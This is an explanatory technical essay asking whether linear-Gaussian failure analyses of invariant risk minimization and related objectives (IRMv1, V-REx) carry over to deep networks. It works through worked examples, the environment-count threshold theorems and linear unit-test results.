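# Do linear-Gaussian failure analyses of invariance objectives hold for deep networks?

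## What are invariance objectives, and what would it mean for a linear result about them to transfer?

An invariance objective is a rule for training a machine-learning model on data from several sources, such as images from several hospitals. Like ordinary training, it rewards low error, but it also penalizes some kind of difference between the sources. The aim is a model that keeps working on sources absent from its training data. The best-known invariance objective is invariant risk minimization (IRM), introduced in 2019. Within about a year, other researchers had proved that IRM and several related objectives can fail. Most of these proofs assume linear maps, Gaussian (bell-curve) variables and unlimited data. In practice, people want to train deep neural networks, which are nonlinear, learn their own features and train on finite data. Asking whether the proofs hold for those networks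 raises several questions, which can be separated once the objectives are defined.

### Environments and ordinary training

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019), the paper that introduced IRM, starts with an example about classifying pictures of cows and camels. Most cows in the training pictures stand in green pastures, and most camels stand in deserts. A network that learns to equate green with cows does well in training but misclassifies a cow on a beach. If the training pictures come from two countries, and 80% of the cows stand on grass in one and 90% in the other, then grass predicts cows well in both countries, but not equally well. That variation is a clue that the background is unreliable.

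Each country in this story is an *environment*, one of several labeled data distributions for the same task. The animal's shape is an *invariant feature* because its relation to the label is the same in every environment. Grass is an *environment-dependent feature*, also called a spurious feature in many papers.

Ordinary training throws the clue away. Write $R^e(f)$ for the risk of a model $f$ in environment $e$, that is, its average loss there. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) pools all the examples and minimizes the average loss, which for environments of equal size means

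$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} R^e(f).$$

Arjovsky and colleagues instead want a model whose *worst* risk is low over a much larger set of environments, most of them never seen. This goal is well defined only once the possible environments are specified, so they use a structural equation model to define them. This structural model has one equation per variable, which computes that variable from its direct causes and independent noise. An intervention replaces one or more equations, and each intervention yields a new environment. Allowed interventions can change the inputs in almost any way. They can also change how noisy the label is, within a finite range, but they must not change the label's average given its direct causes.

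### A worked example

The standard illustration, also from Arjovsky and colleagues, has two inputs and a numerical target:

$$X_1 = \text{noise of variance } e^2,\qquad Y = X_1 + \text{noise of variance } e^2,\qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise of variance } 1.$$

So $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The number $e$ sets the noise level and differs between environments. Least-squares regression on $X_1$ alone gives the coefficient 1 whatever $e$ is. Regression on $X_2$ alone gives $e^2/(e^2+\tfrac12)$, and regression on both gives $1/(e^2+1)$ for $X_1$ and $e^2/(e^2+1)$ for $X_2$. For two environments, $e=1$ and $e=2$, the numbers are these:

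| Inputs used | Coefficients at e = 1 | Coefficients at e = 2 | Squared error at e = 1 | Squared error at e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| X₂ only | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| both | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The only stable regression is also the least accurate. $X_2$ contains the noise that went into $Y$, and $X_1$ carries no information about that noise, so any method that minimizes only training error will use $X_2$.

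To see what ERM does with the pooled data, take a predictor $aX_1+bX_2$. Substituting the equations gives its risk in environment $e$:

$$R^e = e^2\left[(a+b-1)^2+(1-b)^2\right]+b^2.$$

The average of $e^2$ over the two environments is 2.5, and the pooled error is smallest at $a=2/7$, $b=5/7$. ERM thus puts most of its weight on the environment-dependent input. Its average error is 0.71, compared with 2.5 for the predictor that uses only $X_1$.

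When $e$ changes, the ERM predictor can do much worse than the $X_1$ predictor. Its error is $0.08e^2+0.51$, while the $X_1$ predictor's is $e^2$, so at $e=0.1$ the errors are 0.51 and 0.01. But ERM has the lower error for every $e$ above roughly 0.75. The case for invariance therefore rests on the worst environments, which are those that break the link between $Y$ and $X_2$. One of the interventions that Arjovsky and colleagues allow sets $X_2$ to the constant $10^6$, which gives the ERM predictor a squared error of about $5\times10^{11}$ and leaves the $X_1$ predictor's error unchanged.

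### IRM, IRMv1 and V-REx

A neural network divides into two parts. The *feature extractor* $\Phi$ turns an input into a list of numbers, the features, and the *last layer* $w$ is a linear classifier that turns the features into a prediction $w(\Phi(x))$, or $w\circ\Phi$ for short. IRM is a condition on how the two parts fit together:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

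IRM requires a feature extractor for which, with the extractor frozen, the same last layer is optimal in every environment. Among the pairs of extractor and last layer that satisfy this constraint, it selects the one with the lowest total risk. In the worked example, $\Phi(x)=x_1$ satisfies the constraint because $w=1$ is optimal in both environments. Keeping both inputs violates it because the optimal coefficients are 0.5 and 0.5 in one environment and 0.2 and 0.8 in the other.

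Each constraint contains an optimization problem of its own, which makes IRM very hard to solve for a network. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\right\|^2\right].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole network, including the last layer, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient measures whether scaling all predictions slightly up or down would lower an environment's loss. If it would not do so in any environment, the penalty is zero. The multiplier has to stay fixed because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the predictions, by shrinking the output of $\Phi$ and enlarging $w$ to match.

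In the example one can solve this by hand. The gradient for the predictor $aX_1+bX_2$ is

$$2\left\{e^2\left[(a+b)(a+b-1)+b(b-1)\right]+b^2\right\}.$$

With one environment, this gives one equation in two unknowns, and a curve of predictors satisfies it, including the ordinary regression on both inputs. With two different values of $e$, both the square bracket and $b^2$ must be zero, so $b=0$ and $a$ is 0 or 1. The predictor with $a=0$ has twice the error, so IRM returns $X_1$ with coefficient 1. At the ERM solution, the gradients are $+0.61$ at $e=1$ and $-0.61$ at $e=2$. They cancel in the pooled data, which is why ERM selects this solution, but their squares do not cancel.

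The strength $\lambda$ matters too. The $X_1$ predictor has a total risk of 5, compared with 1.43 for ERM, so it achieves a lower IRMv1 objective than the ERM solution only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 4.8. Below that value, IRMv1 can still produce a predictor that relies on $X_2$, even with perfect data and enough environments.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that the scalar multiplier loses no generality for linear predictors, because a linear predictor comes from some invariant representation exactly when this gradient is zero in every environment. They also prove that, with enough sufficiently diverse training environments, a linear predictor that is invariant on those environments is invariant on all of them. They tried but could not find a counterpart for nonlinear networks. The theory supporting IRM is therefore also linear, so the question of transfer applies to these positive results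 as much as to the failure analyses.

A second objective, V-REx, asks for a different sameness. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, add to the total risk a penalty on how much the risks differ:

$$\min_f\ \sum_{e} R^e(f)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}\left(R^1(f),\dots,R^E(f)\right).$$

V-REx resembles IRM, but the two give opposite answers on the worked example. The $X_1$ predictor has risks 1 and 4, so V-REx penalizes it. The risks are equal at both values of $e$ only if the square bracket in the risk formula is zero, which forces $a=0$ and $b=1$. With a large $\lambda$, V-REx therefore uses the *effect* of $Y$ and ignores its cause. Krueger and colleagues derive the same result when only the noise in $Y$ varies between environments, and they show that V-REx recovers the causal predictor when only the noise in $X_2$ varies. They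 consider it reasonable to exclude interventions on $Y$. That exclusion is fair, but a result about one invariance objective need not hold for a similar one, even without neural networks.

### Three senses of transfer

The main linear-Gaussian failure analysis is by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. Their benchmark is the *optimal invariant predictor*, the best predictor that uses all the invariant features and nothing else. They assume infinitely many samples per environment so that any failure is due to the objective and not to a shortage of data. In their linear model, invariant risk minimization (IRM) finds the optimal invariant predictor only if the training environments outnumber the environment-dependent features. If a deep network trained with IRM does badly, three different claims could follow.

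The weakest claim of transfer is that the *outcome* is the same, meaning that the invariance objective does no better than ERM on new environments, as the theory predicted. A stronger claim is that the *mechanism* is the same, so the network fails for the reason given in the proof, for instance because there are too few environments to rule out features that look invariant in training but are not. The strongest claim is that a *quantity* carries over, such as the number of environments needed for the objective to succeed.

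Evidence for the first claim is easy to find. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), who co-authored the IRM paper, concedes that the empirical evidence for IRM as superior to ERM "was limited". But the reasons he gives are that labels carry only a few bits of information per example and that the IRM problem is non-convex and computationally hard. The linear proofs assume that the problem is solved exactly, so computational difficulty plays no part in them. They also assume unlimited examples, so the small amount of information in each label is at most loosely related to the failure they describe.

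IRM can also tie with ERM when a network fits its training data almost perfectly. Colored MNIST is a test that Arjovsky and colleagues built from images of handwritten digits. The label indicates whether the digit is below 5, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. Color agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments but only 10% of the time in the test environment. A small network trained with ERM reached 17.1% test accuracy and one trained with IRMv1 reached 66.9%, where 75% is the most that shape alone allows. Krueger and colleagues then trained a network on this task by plain ERM for a long time and found that both penalties fell even though training used neither. The network had fitted the training examples almost perfectly, so the loss in every environment was near zero, as were the losses' gradients and the differences between the losses. In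 that state the penalties have almost no effect on training, and IRM would look like ERM however many environments there were.

IRM can also tie with ERM when nothing has failed. If the environments differ only in which inputs are common, and the relation of label to input is fixed, then a model that uses the whole input is already invariant. Krueger and colleagues point out that IRM should not be expected to beat ERM there. A badly chosen $\lambda$ can also produce a tie, as in the worked example. Since several explanations predict a tie, observing one hardly favors any of them. A deep network that matches the outcome of a linear analysis is therefore weak evidence that the same mechanism is at work, and even weaker evidence that any particular number carries over.

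An experiment can separate the two explanations only if they predict different results. Adding environments should fix IRM's failure if the linear account is right, but do little if the network has memorized its training set. Stopping training earlier should show roughly the opposite pattern, helping mainly if the network has memorized.

Quantities are the most demanding test, because rival explanations rarely predict the same number. A recent attempt is by Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*. They study a miniature two-layer model in which a feature's coefficient is a product of two weights, and they derive the penalty strength at which the feature drops out altogether:

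$$\lambda_c=\frac{a^2/\mu-\mu}{\gamma},$$

where $a$ is how well the feature predicts the target, $\mu$ is the strength of weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) and $\gamma$ is the feature's sensitivity to the environment. That holds for a penalty on the square of one weight. A penalty on the square of the product only shrinks the coefficient and never removes it. Wang and colleagues report that experiments on small nonlinear networks, including a task built from MNIST, bear out these predictions. It is encouraging for quantitative transfer, with the reservation that the formula is exact only in the miniature model and that the cleanest tests use penalties built from a known $\gamma$, which nobody has for photographs.

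However, a wrong prediction of how many environments a network needs does not refute the mechanism. Nobody can count the environment-dependent features in a set of hospital scans, so a network might need far more or far fewer environments than the linear formula suggests and still fail because it has too few. A single correct prediction proves little either. Colored MNIST has two training environments and, loosely counted, one environment-dependent feature, and IRM beats ERM there, as the linear threshold predicts. To test the threshold, an experimenter would have to vary the number of environments and the number of environment-dependent features and see where success begins.

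## What do the linear-Gaussian models assume, and which failures do they predict?

Rosenfeld and colleagues use a data model with a few parameters to derive that IRM needs more training environments than there are environment-dependent features. The model is simple enough that one can write down every linear predictor that satisfies IRM's constraint, see which ones rely on the wrong features, and trace each step of the derivation back to an assumption.

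### The data model

Each example starts with a label $y$, which is $+1$ with probability $\eta$ and $-1$ otherwise. The label sets the centers of two groups of Gaussian features:

$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The $d_c$ invariant features in $z_c$ have the same mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ in every environment. The $d_e$ environment-dependent features in $z_e$ have a separate mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ for each environment $e$. For complex data such as images, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect fewer environments than invariant features, and far more environment-dependent features than invariant ones.

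The learner receives only an input $x=f(z_c,z_e)$, not the two groups of features themselves. The function $f$ is the same in all environments and never maps two different feature settings to the same input. In the linear version, $f$ is a matrix, so each input coordinate is a weighted sum of the features. The learner gets unlimited examples from each of $E$ training environments, and each example is labeled with its environment.

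Although the label comes first in this recipe, the direction of causation plays no part in the results. Given $z_c$, the log-odds of the label are

$$\frac{2\mu_c}{\sigma_c^2}\cdot z_c+\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta},$$

which is an ordinary logistic regression of $y$ on $z_c$. This formula is also the optimal invariant predictor, the target against which the theorems measure IRM. The examples below use equally common labels ($\eta=\tfrac12$), so that the constant at the end is zero.

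### How a varying feature can look invariant

Suppose a single feature has mean $ym$ and variance $v$ given the label $y$. The log-odds of the label are then $2m/v$ times the feature. If $m$ and $v$ change in proportion across environments, the best coefficient stays the same. For example, if both double from one hospital to the next, the same last layer is optimal in both hospitals, so the feature counts as stable under IRM.

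With several environment-dependent features, the learner can often manufacture such a feature by mixing them. Take two of them and two training environments:

- Environment A has mean $\mu_A=(2,0)$ and variance 1.
- Environment B has mean $\mu_B=(1,1)$ and variance 2.

The mean is proportional to the variance along some direction $p$ of length 1, so $p\cdot\mu_A=1\cdot\tilde\mu$ and $p\cdot\mu_B=2\tilde\mu$ for some number $\tilde\mu$. These two equations and the length condition give $p=(0.316,\,0.949)$ and $\tilde\mu=0.632$. The best coefficient on the feature $p\cdot z_e$ is $2\tilde\mu=1.265$ in both environments, even though neither raw feature has a stable coefficient.

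We now add one invariant feature with mean 0.5 and variance 1. We compute the accuracies using the fact that a Gaussian score with mean $m$ and variance $v$ classifies correctly with probability $F(m/\sqrt v)$, where $F$ is the standard normal distribution function. The last column is for environment C, which is absent from training and has mean $(-2,0)$ and variance 1.

| Features used | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Accuracy in C |
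|---|---|---|---|
| invariant feature only | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| $p\cdot z_e$ only | 74% | 81% | 26% |
| both | 79% | 85% | 43% |

All three predictors satisfy IRM's constraint on A and B. Among all predictors that satisfy it, IRM picks the one with the lowest training risk. The predictor that uses both features (third row) has lower risk than the invariant one in both training environments. Other predictors also satisfy the constraint, but the one IRM returns must do at least as well as the third row on average across the training environments. No predictor built from the invariant feature alone can do that, so IRM returns one that depends on $z_e$. The third-row predictor does worse than a coin toss in C.

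The relation between $p\cdot z_e$ and the label is identical in A and B, so no test of invariance on those two training environments would reveal that this feature is unreliable.

### The threshold theorem

The example generalizes. Call a predictor *feasible* if it satisfies IRM's constraint in every training environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove two statements about the linear model, which together make up their Theorem 5.1:

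- If $E\le d_e$ and the environment means are linearly independent, there is a feasible linear predictor that uses environment-dependent features and has strictly lower risk than the optimal invariant predictor.
- If $E>d_e$, then, under two conditions that exclude degenerate environments, every feasible linear predictor other than the zero predictor uses invariant features only.

A short calculation shows where the counting comes from. Take any linear score $s=a\cdot z_c+b\cdot z_e$. Given the label, it is Gaussian with mean $y(a\cdot\mu_c+b\cdot\mu_e)$ and variance $|a|^2\sigma_c^2+|b|^2\sigma_e^2$. The score is feasible if rescaling it would not help in any environment, which means that its best coefficient is 1, or that twice the mean equals the variance:

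$$2\,(a\cdot\mu_c+b\cdot\mu_e)=|a|^2\sigma_c^2+|b|^2\sigma_e^2\quad\text{for every training environment } e.$$

If the score uses $z_e$ at all, $b$ is not zero, and dividing by $|b|^2$ gives

$$2\,q\cdot\mu_e+k=\sigma_e^2,\qquad q=\frac{b}{|b|^2},\qquad k=\frac{2a\cdot\mu_c-|a|^2\sigma_c^2}{|b|^2}.$$

So a non-invariant score can survive only if, across the training environments, the variance is a linear function of the mean plus a constant.

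To prove the first statement, we keep the correct weights on the invariant features, $a=2\mu_c/\sigma_c^2$. This makes $k=0$ and leaves $E$ linear equations in the $d_e$ entries of $q$, which have a solution if the means are linearly independent and $E\le d_e$. The direction of $q$ is the $p$ of the example. The resulting predictor has lower risk than the optimal invariant predictor because it is the best possible predictor given its features, which include everything the optimal invariant predictor uses plus something informative.

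When $E<d_e$ there are many solutions, and the learner can choose the most predictive one. Each extra environment narrows the choice. In the example, with environment A alone, the best choice is $p=(1,0)$, which classifies A with 98% accuracy. Adding B forces the learner to use a direction that classifies A with 74% accuracy.

The second statement is the reverse of this count. With enough equations, a single $q$ could satisfy them all only by coincidence, so $b$ must be zero. Suppose environment C is added to the training set. In C the best coefficient on $p\cdot z_e$ is $-1.265$, the opposite of its value in A and B, so the old feature is no longer feasible. The three equations for $q$ and $k$ still have a solution, $q=(0,\tfrac12)$ and $k=1$, which means $b=(0,2)$. But that solution requires $2a\mu_c-a^2\sigma_c^2=4$, and with an invariant feature of mean 0.5 and variance 1 the left side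 never exceeds 0.25, so only invariant predictors are left.

This last step depended on the invariant feature being weak, which points to a small correction of the theorem. Rosenfeld and colleagues require that no mean be a weighted average of the others (the weights may be negative but sum to one). They also assume that a ratio, built from the variances and the weights that express one mean through the others, differs between at least two environments. This second condition can never hold with exactly $d_e+1$ environments whose means span all $d_e$ dimensions, because the means then obey a single linear relation, $\sum_i c_i\mu_i=0$, and the ratio equals $\sum_i c_i\sigma_i^2/\sum_i c_i$ for every environment. Since $k$ is an additional unknown in the equation above, $d_e+1$ environments can still leave a non-invariant solution.

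IRM can rank a predictor that uses environment-dependent features above the invariant one even when the environments outnumber those features. In an example with two environments, the only environment-dependent feature, $z_e$, has mean 2 and variance 1 in the first environment and mean 2.5 and variance 2 in the second. The only invariant feature, $z_c$, has mean 1 and variance 1. The score $3z_c+z_e$ has mean 5 and variance 10 in the first environment and mean 5.5 and variance 11 in the second, so its variance is twice its mean in both. Its accuracy is 94% and 95%, compared with 84% for $z_c$ alone, and IRM ranks it above $z_c$. In a new environment where $z_e$ has mean $-2$ and variance 1, the score's accuracy is 62%.

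The guarantee therefore requires at least $d_e+2$ environments in general, but only $d_e+1$ if all environments share the same variance, because the extra solution then disappears. The difference is irrelevant to someone with five hospitals and thousands of candidate features, but it matters to an experimenter who varies $E$ to find the exact point at which IRM begins to succeed.

### Predictors that ignore the invariant features

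One might hope that the damage below the threshold is mild. The theorem guarantees only that some non-invariant predictor has lower risk, and a trace of environmental information would be enough for that. Theorem 5.3 of Rosenfeld and colleagues removes this hope for many parameter settings. Suppose again that $E\le d_e$ and the means are linearly independent. Then the feature $p\cdot z_e$ *on its own*, with no invariant features at all, is feasible and makes fewer errors than the optimal invariant predictor in every environment where

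$$\sigma_e\tilde\mu>\frac{|\mu_c|}{\sigma_c}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\,\sigma_e\tilde\mu\,\frac{|\mu_c|}{\sigma_c}\ \ge\ \left|\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right|.$$

The first condition requires the manufactured feature to be more informative, as measured by signal-to-noise ratio, than all the invariant features together. In the worked example, the left side is 0.63 in A and 0.89 in B, and the right side is 0.5, so the second row of the table beats the first in both training environments. The second condition excludes very unbalanced labels and always holds when the two labels are equally common.

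How often the first condition holds depends on the geometry of the means, and $\tilde\mu$ has no simple formula, so Rosenfeld and colleagues simulated it. They drew a common center for the environment means, scattered the means around it with four times the variance per coordinate, and gave all environments the same feature variance. When the feature variance was 1, $\sigma_e\tilde\mu$ closely followed $\sqrt{d_e-E}$. If the entries of $\mu_c$ are standard normal, the invariant features have a signal-to-noise ratio of about $\sqrt{d_c}$, so the purely environmental predictor outperforms the invariant one until $E$ reaches roughly $d_e-d_c$. With 100 environment-dependent and 10 invariant features, this happens at about 90 environments.

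That estimate depends on the assumption that each invariant feature is about as informative as each environment-dependent one. In a task where the invariant features nearly determine the label, such as reading clean digits, the crossover would come much earlier, and IRM's solution would use environment-dependent features to supplement the invariant ones. Theorem 5.1 still applies there, but the failure does less harm.

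V-REx, which penalizes differences in risk between environments, has the same weakness, though the direction $p$ is slightly different. Error rates are equal across environments when the mean along $p$ is proportional to the standard deviation. For A and B this gives $p=(0.48,\,0.88)$, which is right 83% of the time in both environments, so a penalty on differences in error rate is zero. In C it is right 17% of the time. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove the general version of this result for error rates. For the logistic loss, they prove a counterpart of the first half of Theorem 5.1, with the extra assumption that all environments have the same variance.

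### Where the environment count comes from

The original IRM paper contains an environment count of its own, and it is larger. Its Theorem 9 treats regression, with a target that depends linearly on hidden invariant variables and an input that is a linear mix of those and other variables. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that if a feature extractor of rank $r$ (one that produces $r$ independent features) elicits an invariant predictor on the training environments, the predictor is invariant on all environments, provided that more than

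$$d-r+\frac dr$$

sufficiently diverse training environments are available, where $d$ is the dimension of the *input*. Their proof does not need Gaussian data.

The worked example has three features and a one-dimensional extractor, so the formula requires more than 5 environments. The Colored MNIST images used in the IRM paper have 392 inputs (14 by 14 pixels in two color channels), so a linear predictor with a one-dimensional extractor would need more than 783. Arjovsky and colleagues describe the theorem as pessimistic and report that two environments were often enough in their experiments. They conjecture that, in such problems, only the invariant representation can match the average label in two different environments.

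Rosenfeld and colleagues also object that the theorem does not describe the solution IRM returns, because it requires fewer environments for extractors of higher rank and the IRM objective does not favor high rank. They add that the required number of environments grows with the number of pixels even when a few factors generate the image, whereas in their own result it grows only with the number of environment-dependent factors. Finally, Arjovsky and colleagues give no lower bound, so IRM might succeed with fewer environments than their theorem requires. The first half of Theorem 5.1 supplies a lower bound for the Gaussian model.

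The required number of environments grows with $d_e$ mostly because of the objective, not because of how much information the environments carry. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) keeps the same data model but replaces IRM with direct estimates of means and covariances. Its first method compares the average input of the positive class across environments. Only the environment-dependent part of that average changes, so any direction in which the average stays fixed depends on invariant features alone, and $d_e+1$ environments are enough to find these directions. In the two-environment case above, where IRM learns $3z_c+z_e$, this method would recover $z_c$ exactly.

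Their second method compares covariances and needs only two environments, however large $d_e$ is. Within a class, the covariance of the features is $\sigma_c^2$ on the invariant part and $\sigma_e^2$ on the rest. Subtracting one environment's covariance from another's cancels the invariant part, so the method keeps the directions in which the difference is zero. This works as long as the two environments differ in $\sigma_e$.

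In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) let the environment-dependent features have arbitrary covariance matrices with random noise added, instead of one variance for all of them. IRM still fails when $E\le d_e$. The argument is nearly the same, and shows that there is a direction along which the mean equals the variance in every training environment. ERM can also fail in this model. For a family of hard cases, Chen and colleagues prove that any linear classifier above a certain accuracy in all training environments is wrong at least half the time once the environment-dependent means change sign.

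Their own algorithm works in rounds. Each round finds the largest set of feature combinations whose covariance within each class is the same across a few environments, discards everything else, and moves on to a new group of environments. A combination that matches by accident in one group is unlikely to match in the next, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of $d_e$. They note that in their model, too, a simple algorithm needs only a constant number of environments, but they call it extremely brittle and tied to the data model. The covariance method of Wang and colleagues calls for some of the same caution, because it requires the within-class covariance of the invariant features to be exactly constant.

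These results limit what we can infer from the threshold about a deep network. If a network trained with IRM fails with few environments, the linear theory may explain the failure, but it also implies that a different objective could have succeeded on the same data.

### A failure that more environments do not cure

In the Gaussian model, the log-odds are exactly linear in the features, so two environments with the same best linear coefficient also have the same overall relation between feature and label, which works in IRM's favor. Without Gaussian features, environments can share that coefficient and still differ in how the label depends on the feature. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella et al., 2021) shows this in a model with only two binary inputs, an abstraction of Colored MNIST.

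The label $Y$ is $\pm1$ with equal probability. The first input $X_1$ (the digit's class) equals $Y$ except when flipped, which happens with the same probability $\alpha$ in every environment. The second input $X_2$ (the color) also equals $Y$ except when flipped, but its flip probability $\beta_e$ varies across environments. The invariant predictor uses only $X_1$ and, for squared loss, outputs $\pm(1-2\alpha)$.

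Consider predictors that output $u$ when both inputs are $+1$ and $v$ when only $X_1$ is, with the signs reversed for the opposite inputs. Written out, the condition for a zero IRMv1 penalty has the form (something) $+\ \beta_e\,\times$ (something else) $=0$. Two distinct values of $\beta_e$ force both parts to be zero, and from then on the condition holds for *every* value of $\beta_e$. A third environment, or a thousandth, excludes nothing further. The two parts are

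$$(1-\alpha)u^2+\alpha v^2=(1-\alpha)u-\alpha v,\qquad (1-2\alpha)(u^2-v^2)=u-v.$$

The second equation holds if $u=v$, which leads to the invariant predictor or the zero predictor, or if $u+v=1/(1-2\alpha)$. Substituting the latter into the first equation gives a quadratic that has distinct real roots when $\alpha$ is below 0.146 or above 0.854. Colored MNIST has $\alpha=0.25$, which is in neither range. At $\alpha=0.1$, the extra solution is $u=0.956$, $v=0.294$, which depends on $X_2$.

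With training environments $\beta=0.2$ and $\beta=0.25$, this predictor has lower training loss than the invariant one, so IRM with a linear last layer selects it. Kamath and colleagues compare the losses (half the squared error) in a test environment with $\beta=0.9$, where color usually indicates the wrong label. The loss is 0.18 for the invariant predictor, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for IRM's choice, so IRM relies on color *more* than ordinary training does. As the penalty strength $\lambda$ grows from zero to infinity, IRMv1 moves smoothly from the ERM solution to this worse one. Adding environments with $\beta$ below 0.28 does not change IRM's choice, because the extra solution has lower loss than the invariant one in all of them. Adding environments in which color is much less predictive would help by raising the extra solution's training loss, although that solution would remain feasible.

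The penalty misses the problem because it measures only the effect of rescaling the whole output. Where the predictor outputs 0.956, the average label is 0.946 in the first environment and 0.929 in the second. Where it outputs 0.294, the averages are 0.385 and 0.5. Because these averages differ between environments, the predictor is not invariant in the sense IRM intends. But within each environment, the errors at the two output levels cancel when both outputs can only be rescaled by the same factor. If the last layer could be any function of the features, IRM would detect the differences and choose the invariant predictor. Kamath and colleagues find a similar case for the logistic loss, at $\alpha=0.05$.

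A network could therefore fail for either of two reasons. In the Gaussian model, there are too few training environments to show that a feature is unreliable, and adding more fixes the problem. In the two-bit model, the environments do show that the feature is unreliable, but a linear last layer cannot detect this. If adding environments brings no improvement, that is evidence against the first mechanism but not the second.

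At least one objective still works when the features are non-Gaussian. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes an alternative objective, MRI-v1, and proves that it removes every environment-dependent feature from a linear predictor when there are more than $d_e$ environments in general position, regardless of how the features are generated from the label.

### Which step uses which assumption

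The negative half of Rosenfeld and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 needs fewer assumptions than the positive half. It says that a bad solution exists, so a single predictor is enough to prove it. If $f$ is nonlinear but the feature extractor is flexible enough to undo it, the extractor can still compute $z_c$ and $p\cdot z_e$, and this pair is as feasible and as accurate as when $f$ is linear. The bad solution is therefore available to a sufficiently expressive network whenever $E\le d_e$.

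The positive result covers all feasible predictors, and it holds because a linear extractor has a limited number of weights for the environments to constrain. A nonlinear extractor has no such limit, and for that case Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a nearly feasible predictor that behaves like ERM far from the training environments. The hope that IRM will work with enough environments therefore depends on linearity much more than the prediction that it will fail with few.

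Unlimited data matters because the constraint is an exact equation. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three two-bit environments for which IRM finds the invariant predictor. When they shift the flip probabilities by at most 0.005, roughly as a finite sample would, only the zero predictor still satisfies the constraint exactly. IRMv1 with a moderate $\lambda$ is robust to the same shift, but at some larger $\lambda$ it abruptly collapses to zero.

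The assumption that the invariant features form a cleanly separated block also matters, because it ensures that there is one best invariant predictor, whose risk is the same in every environment. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two inputs, each of which supports an invariant predictor on its own, while no invariant predictor uses both. The first predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The second has a loss of $0.47+0.09\,\theta_e$, where $\theta_e$ varies between environments. If $\theta_e$ is negative in all training environments, IRM picks the second predictor, which has a higher loss than the first in any environment where $\theta_e$ is positive, even though IRM has identified the invariances correctly.

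| Assumption | Step that uses it | What changes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map from features to input | A linear extractor can compute any score $a\cdot z_c+b\cdot z_e$ | The bad solution remains if the extractor can undo the map; the guarantee for large $E$ does not carry over |
| Gaussian features | The log-odds are linear, so one ratio of mean to variance fixes the whole relation to the label | Equal coefficients can conceal different relations, as in the two-bit model |
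| Linear feature extractor | Each environment removes one degree of freedom until $b=0$ | No comparable count of environments is available |
| Global optimum | "A better non-invariant solution exists" becomes "IRM returns a non-invariant solution"; above the threshold, it also excludes the zero predictor | Training may miss the bad solution, or miss the good one |
| Unlimited data | The constraint holds exactly in every environment | Exactly feasible predictors usually vanish, except for zero |
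| Separate invariant features, independent of $z_e$ given the label | The log-odds add up, so the weights on $z_c$ stay correct when $p\cdot z_e$ joins them; the target predictor is unique | Several invariant predictors can compete, and training risk may favor the wrong one |

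## Do the predicted failures appear in controlled experiments, from linear models to neural networks?

The threshold theorem assumes unlimited data and a problem solved exactly. Testing it on trained models requires knowing which features are invariant, so the cleanest tests use artificial data. The models tested range from linear models with ten inputs to neural networks that classify altered images of digits.

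### Six linear tests

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) proposed three linear problems and a scrambled version of each. By default, a problem has five invariant features, five environment-dependent features and three environments with 10,000 examples each.

| Problem | Invariant features | Environment-dependent features | What differs between environments |
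|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Causes and effects (regression) | Causes of the target | Effects of the target | The noise level of the causes and the target |
| 2. Cows and camels | The animal, on a scale 100 times smaller than the background | The background, which matches the animal 95%, 97% or 99% of the time | That percentage, and the share of cows |
| 3. Small invariant margin | Class means of ±0.1 per feature | Class means about ten times larger | The class means of the environment-dependent features, drawn at random |

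In the scrambled versions, the learner sees the features only after a fixed random rotation, so every input coordinate mixes the two kinds of features. The test data contain the environment-dependent features in shuffled order, which hurts only models that use them. An "oracle" that trains on shuffled data shows what error is achievable.

Besides ERM and IRMv1, Aubin and colleagues ran two other methods. IGA, which comes from Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?*, penalizes the variance of the loss gradient across environments. AND-mask changes a weight only when most environments agree on the sign of the change. Averaged over the three environments, the test errors on the unscrambled problems were:

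| Problem | ERM | IRMv1 | IGA | AND-mask | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (squared error) | 13.4 | 11.2 | 17.5 | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| 2 (share wrong) | 42% | 45% | 45% | 44% | 0% |
| 3 (share wrong) | 48% | 49% | 47% | 34% | 0% |

IRMv1 succeeds on one problem out of three, and the reasons differ from problem to problem.

Problem 3 is the Gaussian model behind the threshold theorem, with the same feature variance in every environment. In that case, IRM's guarantee requires at least $d_e+1$ environments, which is six here. With three, IRMv1 does no better than guessing. Aubin and colleagues varied the number of environments from two to ten and found that IRMv1 came close to the oracle at about six. When they kept three environments and added environment-dependent features, every method got worse. I wouldn't expect such a test to match the predicted threshold more closely, because the error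 falls gradually, with no exact starting point.

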